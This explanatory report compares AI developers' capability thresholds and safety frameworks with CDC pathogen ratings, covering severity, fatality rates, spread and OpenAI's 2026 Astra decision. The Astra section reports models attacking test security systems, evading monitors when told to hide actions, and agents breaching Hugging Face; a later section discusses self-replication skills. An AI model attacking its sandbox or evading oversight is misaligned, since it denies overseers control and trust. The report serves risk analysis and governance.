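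OpenAI (2026) included manipulation again a year later in a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Published in May, it explains how OpenAI's practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's main guide to the most serious risks. The new framework names four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It includes a table of capability tiers for each category except manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand.

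So OpenAI again recognises manipulation as a serious risk but has not published a level of ability at which a model would need more protection. Monitoring suits influence campaigns, which involve many messages and accounts that a test of a single model would miss, but it means OpenAI learns about the danger when people are already using the model. Google also tests for manipulation beforehand. According to its contents list, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on a new model, has about eleven pages assessing the model against a manipulation threshold, more than it has for either CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Google evidently considers the ability measurable enough to try, though the length of the assessment does not show that the test is good.

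### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each Tracked Category. A model reaches High when its capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. It reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of severe harm through a new kind of route with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release the model. The 2023 version also had low and medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they didn't affect its decisions.

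The table paraphrases the thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. A hardened system is one whose owners have strengthened it against attack.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved. |
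| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws. | The model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and develops working exploits for them without human help, or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. |
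| What OpenAI must do | Apply strong security, and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. |

OpenAI distinguishes Critical from High capability in biology by who receives the help and whether the threat is new. In cybersecurity, it does so by how well defended the targets are and how much of the work the model does alone. A capability must pass every test to become a Tracked Category, but a model then has to meet only one of the two Critical conditions in that category to cross the threshold.

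The biological threshold also draws on the pathogen lists. OpenAI gives "a novel CDC Class A biological agent" as an example of a highly dangerous new threat, apparently meaning CDC's Category A, and explains the class as "high mortality, ease of transmission". CDC's ratings do not quite support that explanation, since botulism and anthrax are in Category A despite scoring zero for spread between people. Evaluators who followed OpenAI's explanation might overlook a new poison as deadly as botulinum toxin, even though it would fit the category. The category also reflects fear and the need for stockpiles, which makes it an imprecise measure for setting a threshold.

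Terms in the cyber thresholds such as "reasonably hardened", "many" and "operationally relevant" leave room for judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity. It says the 2025 version connects tests with safeguards more clearly than the old one, but is not much of a commitment because OpenAI never says how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

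To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and compares the results with warning scores it chose in advance. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, including trials with outside experts. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. Some of its tests can show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has crossed it. As at CDC, people make the decision by weighing the numbers with all the other evidence.

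### How Google, Anthropic and Meta set theirs

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, each describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path if nobody took protective measures. Two of the five levels cover AI research, and CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have one each. Google, like OpenAI, considers manipulation exploratory, but it still defines a level for it, reached when a model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations.

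Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but less than severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new edition, notes that the tracked level for CBRN is very similar to the critical one. Both concern a model that helps attackers with low to medium resources, but they differ in how much harm the attackers could then do. Google applies milder measures at the lower level, which fits its previously stated aim of addressing risks in proportion to their severity (Google DeepMind, 2025). The division between the two levels resembles the one between Tier 1 and the other select agents.

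The second tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to understand its circumstances and act without detection. Google also uses an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, as a warning that a model may reach that level before the next scheduled assessment. In version 3.1, Google raised the security it recommends for models that reach the critical level in CBRN, cyberattacks or manipulation, to protect their weights from insiders and non-state attackers.

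The same label can mean different things at different companies. Google's Critical level for CBRN does not require a new kind of weapon or a model that works alone, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. The two companies use similar baselines, since Google compares a model with a world without generative AI and OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021. But if one company's model is below Critical and the other's is not, that is little evidence of which is more dangerous.

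A model reaches one of Google's research thresholds only once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. OpenAI has a similar measure for self-improvement, which a model meets if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Such evidence is more convincing than a test score, but it is available only after progress has sped up. OpenAI therefore also uses an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and meeting either measure is enough for a model to be rated Critical. Google's other research threshold is similar to this earlier sign, since a model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams at about the same cost.

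Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy sets separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, including help for teams with moderate resources and expert backing. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High threshold for biology, and CB-2 is close to the first half of its Critical threshold. The companies have evidently learned from each other, and OpenAI says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

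Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes rather than from capabilities. Meta worked out scenarios that could lead to those outcomes, then identified the abilities a model would need for each. A model reached the top threshold if it would uniquely enable somebody to carry out one of the scenarios, and Meta would then stop developing it. Starting from outcomes keeps attention on the harm and avoids restricting abilities that merely sound alarming, but the developer has to think of the scenario first. A company that starts from a broad field such as biology may notice a worrying ability before anyone has worked out how an attacker would use it.

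### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Besides capability thresholds, developers and lawmakers use risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ such operations, and California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

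Suppose a company will accept at most one expected death a year from misuse of a model. Its analysts estimate that, in any year, the model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people:

5,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 expected deaths a year

The model is over the limit. The company then restricts access to vetted customers, which the analysts believe reduces the chance to 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths fall to 0.5 a year, which puts the model under the limit. The risk threshold reflects the new safeguard, but thresholds based on capability or training computation do not, because the model's abilities and the amount of computation used to train it have not changed.

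A risk threshold therefore addresses what people care about, but it requires a probability, and the analysts in this example made one up. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to estimate it. A capability threshold avoids this problem because evaluators can test a model before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't account for how many people would want to misuse the capability or how well society could respond.

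Compute is easy to measure and known before training begins, so a company can use a compute threshold to learn early which rules will apply. But compute is the poorest guide to danger. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before. A fixed compute threshold will cover some harmless large models and miss some dangerous smaller ones. It works better for deciding which models need testing than for deciding which need restricting.

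In practice the kinds of threshold overlap. OpenAI calls the levels in its governance framework "risk tiers", but the third tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical capability threshold almost word for word. Google's threshold for CBRN weapons describes an ability by the "additional expected harm" it produces, so applying it strictly would require an estimate of risk.

Most developers have avoided saying how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and responds to risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. A company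 that adopted the best practice found in the twelve frameworks for each criterion would have scored 52 percent.

The scores are based on companies' documents, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. A company could also raise its score by publishing a numerical limit it cannot reliably check. But the low scores on risk tolerance point to a real gap. A capability threshold depends on a judgement of how much danger is too much, and unless a company states its tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether its threshold is too high or too low.

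### The decision on Astra

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, so this does not necessarily mean it had proved that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also treated as High.

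In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra, a more capable model then in development, was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended automatic monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

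OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. The new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computation as the models it monitored. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody had been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because the company had underestimated it.

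On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Because it might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently discovered flaws in a browser component. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led trials, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

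The evidence strongly supports the claim that Astra can do this kind of work by itself. The threshold refers to many critical systems, though, and the evidence for that breadth is weaker because the examples come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI evidently decided that strong results on a few difficult targets were enough to infer that Astra could succeed against many others. That was reasonable, because waiting until the model had broken into many critical systems would have meant waiting until the harm had occurred.

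Two days later OpenAI released the model but restricted its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses.

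The case for releasing Astra rested partly on how it tends to behave. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. In a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to hide what it was doing.

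OpenAI's framework for these decisions requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI complied depends on how one reads the text. On a lenient reading, the halt applies only once a model has reached Critical. By 1 September, OpenAI had described stricter isolation, monitoring and access rules that it judged sufficient. On this reading, the August pauses went further than the framework required.

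A stricter reading of the document is at least as natural. It calls for extreme caution with any model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, and for additional safeguards during development. By 7 August the company had reason to expect this, yet it continued smaller-scale training and restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before the declaration. The 2025 text describes the High standard in some detail but has no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It did not update it, and instead decided for itself, model by model, which safeguards were enough.

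The Next Web described the 18 August announcement as a rewrite of the framework, while OpenAI said it would "evolve" the document and involve outside organisations. There is also some dispute about who would do the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, a claim the company denies.

By the end of November 2026 OpenAI did not appear to have published a new version, but it had changed its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. The company now also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It believes frontier models should train without live internet access. It held back Astra's successor,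 GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards required more time.

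## Severity: how much harm counts

Every AI threshold described so far depends on a judgement about how severe a harm must be to justify a restriction. Severity is the size of the harm if it happens, regardless of its probability. A 1 in 10 chance of an event that would kill ten people carries an expected harm of one death, as does a 1 in a million chance of an event that would kill a million, but the second event is 100,000 times more severe.

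The CDC's 1999 ranking of biological agents also left out probability, for lack of information. Rotz and colleagues considered explosives and firearms the most likely weapons, and thought a small biological attack might be more likely than a large one because it is less complicated. In 1984, for example, someone deliberately contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with *Salmonella*. Rotz and colleagues still ranked the agents on the assumption of a large attack, because its consequences would be catastrophic. This was a sensible way to deal with missing information, but it means that an agent's place in Category A is not evidence that anyone plans to use it.

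### Why a measured fatality rate can mislead

The case fatality rate counts only known patients, so it depends on which infections doctors find as well as on the disease itself. People with mild symptoms often stay at home, and people with no symptoms have no reason to see a doctor, so the known cases tend to be the worst ones.

Japanese encephalitis, a mosquito-borne brain infection, has a reported fatality rate of 20 to 30 percent, but about 99 percent of infections cause no symptoms. Out of 10,000 infected people, roughly 100 fall ill and 20 to 30 die, which is 0.2 to 0.3 percent of everyone infected. A 2022 study that scored 73 pathogens made this correction by multiplying the reported rate by the share of infections that are severe. The same correction lowered the rate for West Nile virus from 10 percent to 0.1 percent.

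The team did not correct the rate for every disease with many mild cases. It kept eastern equine encephalitis at 33 percent, although it recorded 95 percent of cases as mild, and Lassa fever at 16.5 to 28 percent, although it recorded 80 percent as mild. The same multiplication would have lowered eastern equine encephalitis to about 1.7 percent and Lassa fever to 3 to 6 percent. The difference may be justified, because a reported rate that already includes mild cases needs no correction. But both viruses are select agents, and their rankings depend partly on this choice.

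Very rare diseases have the same problem, and nobody can correct for it. If four of the five known patients die, the fatality rate is 80 percent, but another 15 mild cases that doctors missed would bring it down to 20 percent. Six of the 73 pathogens had fewer than ten known human cases, and one of them, a Tier 1 relative of the anthrax bacterium, had none. The team limited such pathogens to a rating of 2 out of 10 for deaths and 4 for severity of illness. These limits guard against exaggeration, but they would underrate a virus that is as deadly as its first few cases suggest.

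Medical care also affects the death rate. CDC's 1999 ratings used deaths among untreated patients, a measure of the disease itself. The 2022 team preferred figures from the United States or countries with similar health care, which better reflect what the disease would do in the country making the list.

### From a rate to a number of deaths

A fatality rate alone does not show how many people an outbreak would kill. A simple estimate needs three factors:

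deaths = people exposed × share infected × share of infected people who die

Suppose 100,000 people are exposed to a disease, 20 percent of them become infected, and 0.25 percent of the infected die, as with Japanese encephalitis after the correction:

100,000 × 0.20 × 0.0025 = 50 deaths

An analyst who multiplied the uncorrected rate of 25 percent by the number of people infected would get 5,000 deaths. That would be a mistake, because the rate applies only to known patients.

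The other factors matter just as much. If the corrected rate stays the same but 10 million people are exposed instead of 100,000, the estimate is again 5,000 deaths. A disease that kills few of the people it infects can therefore do as much harm as a much deadlier one that reaches fewer people. With a contagious disease, the number exposed also grows as patients infect others. The estimate leaves out survivors with lasting injuries, which is one reason CDC rated illness and death separately.

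### Where AI rules draw the line

The American statute on select agents requires a "severe threat" but gives no number of deaths. Some AI rules do give numbers, although there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare them with. In each row of the table, harm counts if it reaches either figure.

| Rule | People | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Company policy, April 2025 version |
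| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it | In force; enacted September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

California's law uses these figures to define a "catastrophic risk" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). The harm must come from a single incident, and a frontier model must contribute to it materially in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer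 or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information publicly available in a similar form elsewhere.

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amended act has the same figures as California's. The third route in New York's act is slightly narrower than California's, because a model's escape from control counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The start date is from the official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

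An attack that killed 300 people would be well above the threshold in both state laws but below OpenAI's. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety measures cover many lesser harms. The state laws' lower threshold is easier to justify because it determines which risks a large developer has to assess and describe in its framework, not whether a model is banned.

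Nobody derived these thresholds from evidence about AI. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Legislators later halved that number but kept the $1 billion threshold. Dividing the dollar threshold by the number of people gives $20 million per person in the final law and something like $100 million for OpenAI, whose figures are vaguer. Neither the legislature nor OpenAI presents the two thresholds as equivalent, but letting either one satisfy the rule means treating them as comparable in practice.

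The threshold also applies only to single incidents. If a model helped criminals commit 10,000 separate frauds that cost $200,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold.

### A capability needs a scenario

Nobody can observe the severity of an AI capability the way doctors observe what a pathogen does to the people it infects. The ability to find flaws in software, for example, harms no one until someone applies it to a particular system. The harm then depends on who uses it, what the target is, and how quickly and well people respond.

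The same AI capability can cause very different amounts of harm, depending on who uses it, what they target and how quickly the damage is repaired. To take an invented example, suppose a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid. If the grid's engineers use it on a test copy and repair the flaws it finds, nobody is harmed and the grid becomes safer. Now suppose a hostile group uses it to attack the live grid in midwinter, and the operators need three weeks to restore power. If 10 million people lose their heating and 1 in 5,000 of them die, the attack kills 2,000 people, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If the operators restore power within two hours, perhaps nobody dies. If the group attacks a museum's ticket website instead, the main harm is that visitors have to queue.

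The harm from an accident also depends on which system it affects. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) described an AI coding agent that deletes a table from a live database. This error might cost a small company thousands of dollars. The expert thought the same error in a government database of air passengers would cause "mayhem".

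Developers take their harm scenarios from their threat models. OpenAI's description of its Critical threshold for biology refers both to a threat that could kill millions of people and to society having few safeguards against it. OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

The contrast with pathogens is only partial, since a disease kills more people where hospitals are poor. But the CDC can compare its ratings with what happened to earlier patients. A developer that leaves out a dangerous scenario, or overestimates how fast the response will be, may be unable to discover the mistake before the harm occurs.

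### Worst case or typical case

If severity depends on the scenario, somebody has to choose which scenario counts. People typically use a model that finds software flaws to repair their own systems, which causes almost no harm, so a rule based on typical use would restrict almost nothing. But people can imagine a disaster involving nearly every useful ability, including translation and route planning, so a rule based on the worst imaginable case would restrict far too much.

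The best argument for looking at the worst case is that rare disasters can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose one capability reliably causes ten deaths a year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a million. The second causes no deaths in a typical year, but its expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, a hundred times that of the first. But this argument depends heavily on the probability. If the true chance is 1 in a million, the second capability's expected harm is one death a year, a tenth of the first's.

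OpenAI excludes the most far-fetched scenarios by requiring a plausible path to severe harm. This is reasonable, but it makes a decision that is supposed to be about severity depend partly on likelihood. The worst plausible case is a good basis for deciding what to test, because an unnecessary test usually does much less harm than a missed danger. It is a weaker basis for deciding what to restrict, because a single scenario does not show how likely it is that the harm would be nearly that severe.

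### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate the whole range of outcomes. They used the Delphi method, an anonymous survey repeated over several rounds, where participants see one another's answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of the members completed every round.

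The survey covered 24 risks from AI, and each expert estimated severity only for the risks within their expertise. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. The table shows two of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
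| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

During a trial run, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They didn't extend the level below to match, so a loss of $50 billion has no place on the scale. The levels also fit poorly with the legal thresholds. California's threshold of just over 50 people falls under "substantial", while its $1 billion threshold falls under "severe". On this scale, $100 billion corresponds to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, so financial losses may reach the catastrophe level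 much more easily than deaths do.

One of the 24 risks was "dangerous capabilities", which covers abilities such as weapons development, cyberattack, deception and persuasion, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a model that pursues the wrong goals. Assuming governments and organisations took no further measures against AI risks, the experts put its average severity at 3.49 out of 5, between substantial and severe, and gave it a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. With practical, cost-effective measures in place, they put the chance at 12 percent.

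Two risks with similar average severity can have very different chances of catastrophe. False or misleading information had an average severity of 3.44, almost the same as dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe was only 12.8 percent. A developer would therefore rank dangerous capabilities well above it by chance of catastrophe, but nearly equal to it by average severity.

The experts disagreed most about these extreme outcomes. The study reports a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities. This interval describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, so it can be narrow even when individual answers are far apart. If all 120 experts who claimed expertise in this risk answered, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation (how far answers typically lie from the average) of about 26 percentage points. A panel in which three quarters of the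 experts said 7 percent and a quarter said 65 percent would have the same average and a similar spread.

Experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and this may explain some of that disagreement. One expert wrote that dangerous capabilities had already caused severe harm, citing AI-enhanced drones in the war in Ukraine. Others wrote about future help with biological weapons. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no historical record to check the experts' estimates against.

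The estimates may also be too high. Specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research also found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but those estimates were for much larger disasters (800 million deaths in one case), so they do not show that the panel was wrong.

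A more serious limitation for setting thresholds is that the 21.5 percent figure combines persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development, so a developer cannot use it to decide which needs the strictest limit.

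## Transmissibility: how disease spreads and how AI capabilities spread

The harm a disease does depends partly on how many people it reaches. It can spread by contagion, where each patient can infect others, or by dissemination, where many people catch it from the same source, such as a contaminated water supply. Some diseases are dangerous in only one of these ways.

### Anthrax and smallpox

In the 1999 ratings that Rotz and colleagues describe, CDC scored an agent's ability to spread between people separately from its potential for large-scale production and release. It put anthrax in Category A with three pluses for production and release, despite a zero for spread between people. Smallpox, also in Category A, received one plus for production and release and three for spread.

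Everyone who fell ill from the anthrax letters of 2001 caught the disease from spores, not from another patient. Once the letters stopped and crews had cleaned the buildings, the danger was over. If the same people had caught smallpox instead, each could have started a new chain of infections.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, describe non-transmissible pathogens and toxins as "self-limited". They recommend that governments and developers first test AI models for abilities that could help someone create a transmissible agent, because an unchecked epidemic strains hospitals and forces severe containment measures. They acknowledge that traditional biosafety practice focuses more on smaller, more common accidents. The recommendation makes sense when testers have limited time, but a self-limited disease can still kill many people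 if the first exposure is large enough.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe contagion with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people that one infected person goes on to infect. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and R stays the same. The first generation of infections has R cases, the second has R × R, and the *n*th has R multiplied by itself *n* times:

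new cases in generation *n* = R*ⁿ*

If R is 2, the tenth generation has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 new cases. Adding the original case and all ten generations gives

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 cases

If R is 0.9, each generation is on average a tenth smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out. The expected total, including the original case, is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 cases

The table adds an R of 1.1, which is only slightly above 1.

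| R | Expected new cases in the tenth generation | Expected total after ten generations | Expected total if R never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 7 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 19 | Grows without limit |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,047 | Grows without limit |

After ten generations, outbreaks with an R of 0.9 and 1.1 still look fairly similar. After a hundred, the first has almost certainly ended, while the second has an expected total of more than 150,000 cases. The threshold at R = 1 therefore follows from how infection works, unlike the 50-casualty threshold in California's law, which lawmakers had to choose.

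R has limits as a measure of danger. It is an average, so a single case can fail to start an epidemic even when R is well above 1. In a simple model where R is 2 and infections occur at random, about one outbreak in five dies out by chance. R also falls as people become immune or avoid one another, so no outbreak grows forever. R does not measure speed either. With an R of 2, the tenth generation arrives after 50 days if each generation takes five days, but after 200 days if each takes 20.

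The total number of cases also depends on how many people are infected at the start. If R is below 1, the expected total is that number divided by 1 − R. Ten infected travellers with a disease whose R is 0.9 lead to 100 cases on average. For a non-contagious agent, R is 0, so a single release that infects 5,000 people leads to 5,000 cases. If officials listed agents based on whether R is above 1, they would control the common cold and leave out anthrax.

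### Three meanings of spread for AI

People use "spread" for at least three different things when they talk about AI:

- harm that propagates by itself, as when software copies itself from one computer to another;
- a capability that passes to more people or more models, through published weights, theft, copying or independent development;
- a model that reaches more users.

Self-copying software is the closest match to contagion, because every copy can make further copies. The spread of a capability from one developer to another partly resembles contagion, but people usually have to decide to pass the capability on, and a rival can develop it without any contact with the original. A model's spread to many users is closer to dissemination, since they all receive the same model from one company.

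The distinction affects which protection makes sense. Restricting access can reduce a company's number of users, but it doesn't stop a rival that is about to publish a similar model. Keeping weights secret prevents strangers from copying them, but it doesn't prevent the model from writing a self-copying program.

### Software that copies itself

For self-copying software, R is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. Suppose each copy of a program makes a new copy every five days, and administrators remove each one after four days on average. R is then 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and a single copy leads to an expected total of five, including itself. If administrators take ten days instead, R is 2 and the same program spreads widely. Whether a model crosses a threshold of R = 1 therefore depends partly on how quickly people remove its copies, just as a pathogen's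 R depends partly on the people it infects.

To copy itself, an AI system would need several skills, such as obtaining computing power and installing a working copy on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured such skills separately. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that success rates on these tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. AISI cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed at copying themselves under real conditions.

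A 60 percent success rate on separate skills does not mean that a model can copy itself 60 percent of the time. If copying took five steps in a row and a model had a 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8 percent of the time:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

An AI system with a 90 percent chance of success at each of five steps would complete all of them 59 percent of the time. Progress on the separate skills could therefore sharply raise the overall chance of success. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and a real attempt would probably have obstacles that the tests leave out.

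R can exceed 1 even if the success rate is low. If each copy could make 20 attempts before anyone removed it, an 8 percent chance of success per attempt would give 1.6 new copies on average. A test of whether a model can copy itself once would miss this, because R also depends on how often the model could try and how quickly defenders would notice, which are hard to measure in a laboratory. The results are also a year old, and models have become more capable since.

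Hardware currently limits how widely AI models can copy themselves. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one common program for running it calls for at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 processors. A model of that size could not run on an ordinary office computer, so it would have few places to copy itself to. But some smaller models need only one powerful processor. Self-copying software could also spread without copying the model, by sending it instructions over the internet, but the model's host could then cut off the software's access.

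Among AI capabilities, a threshold at R = 1 would make the most sense for self-replication, yet OpenAI treats self-replication as a Research Category and sets no threshold. This is understandable while nobody can estimate R reliably. But once R passes 1, even a small increase makes a large difference over time, so developers have good reason to set a warning level well below 1.

### How a capability passes to others

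Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers, is the way of spreading capabilities that most resembles contagion. The new model gains abilities through exposure to the other model's outputs, without anyone copying the weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the U.S. government, accused Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic. Kimi K3's test results cannot prove this allegation, since independent research could produce similar scores.

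The comparison with contagion fails in one important way, because downloaded models remain usable. Most people who catch an infection eventually stop being infectious, so an outbreak with R below 1 ends. But if 10,000 people have downloaded a model and nobody ever copies it again, all 10,000 can still use it, even though R for new copies is 0.

A contagious disease spreads through a chain of contact, so isolating patients can stop an outbreak. An AI capability doesn't need such a chain, because a rival company can develop it independently. If ten companies are working towards the same capability, securing one company's model weights may delay the others very little, though it prevents them from getting the capability without doing the work.

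For capabilities, the closest equivalent to the R = 1 threshold is the point at which a developer publishes the weights or loses control of them. Before then, the developer can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that these options are permanently lost afterwards. A single release crosses this threshold, however few people download the model at first. The threshold is sharp, but unlike R = 1, it depends on who controls the model, not on whether the model is dangerous.

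### How far behind open-weight models are

If a capability cannot be contained forever, it is useful to know how long it will take to become widely available. Researchers estimate this delay by comparing open-weight models with the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better than it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also used a general index but looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach the open model's score.

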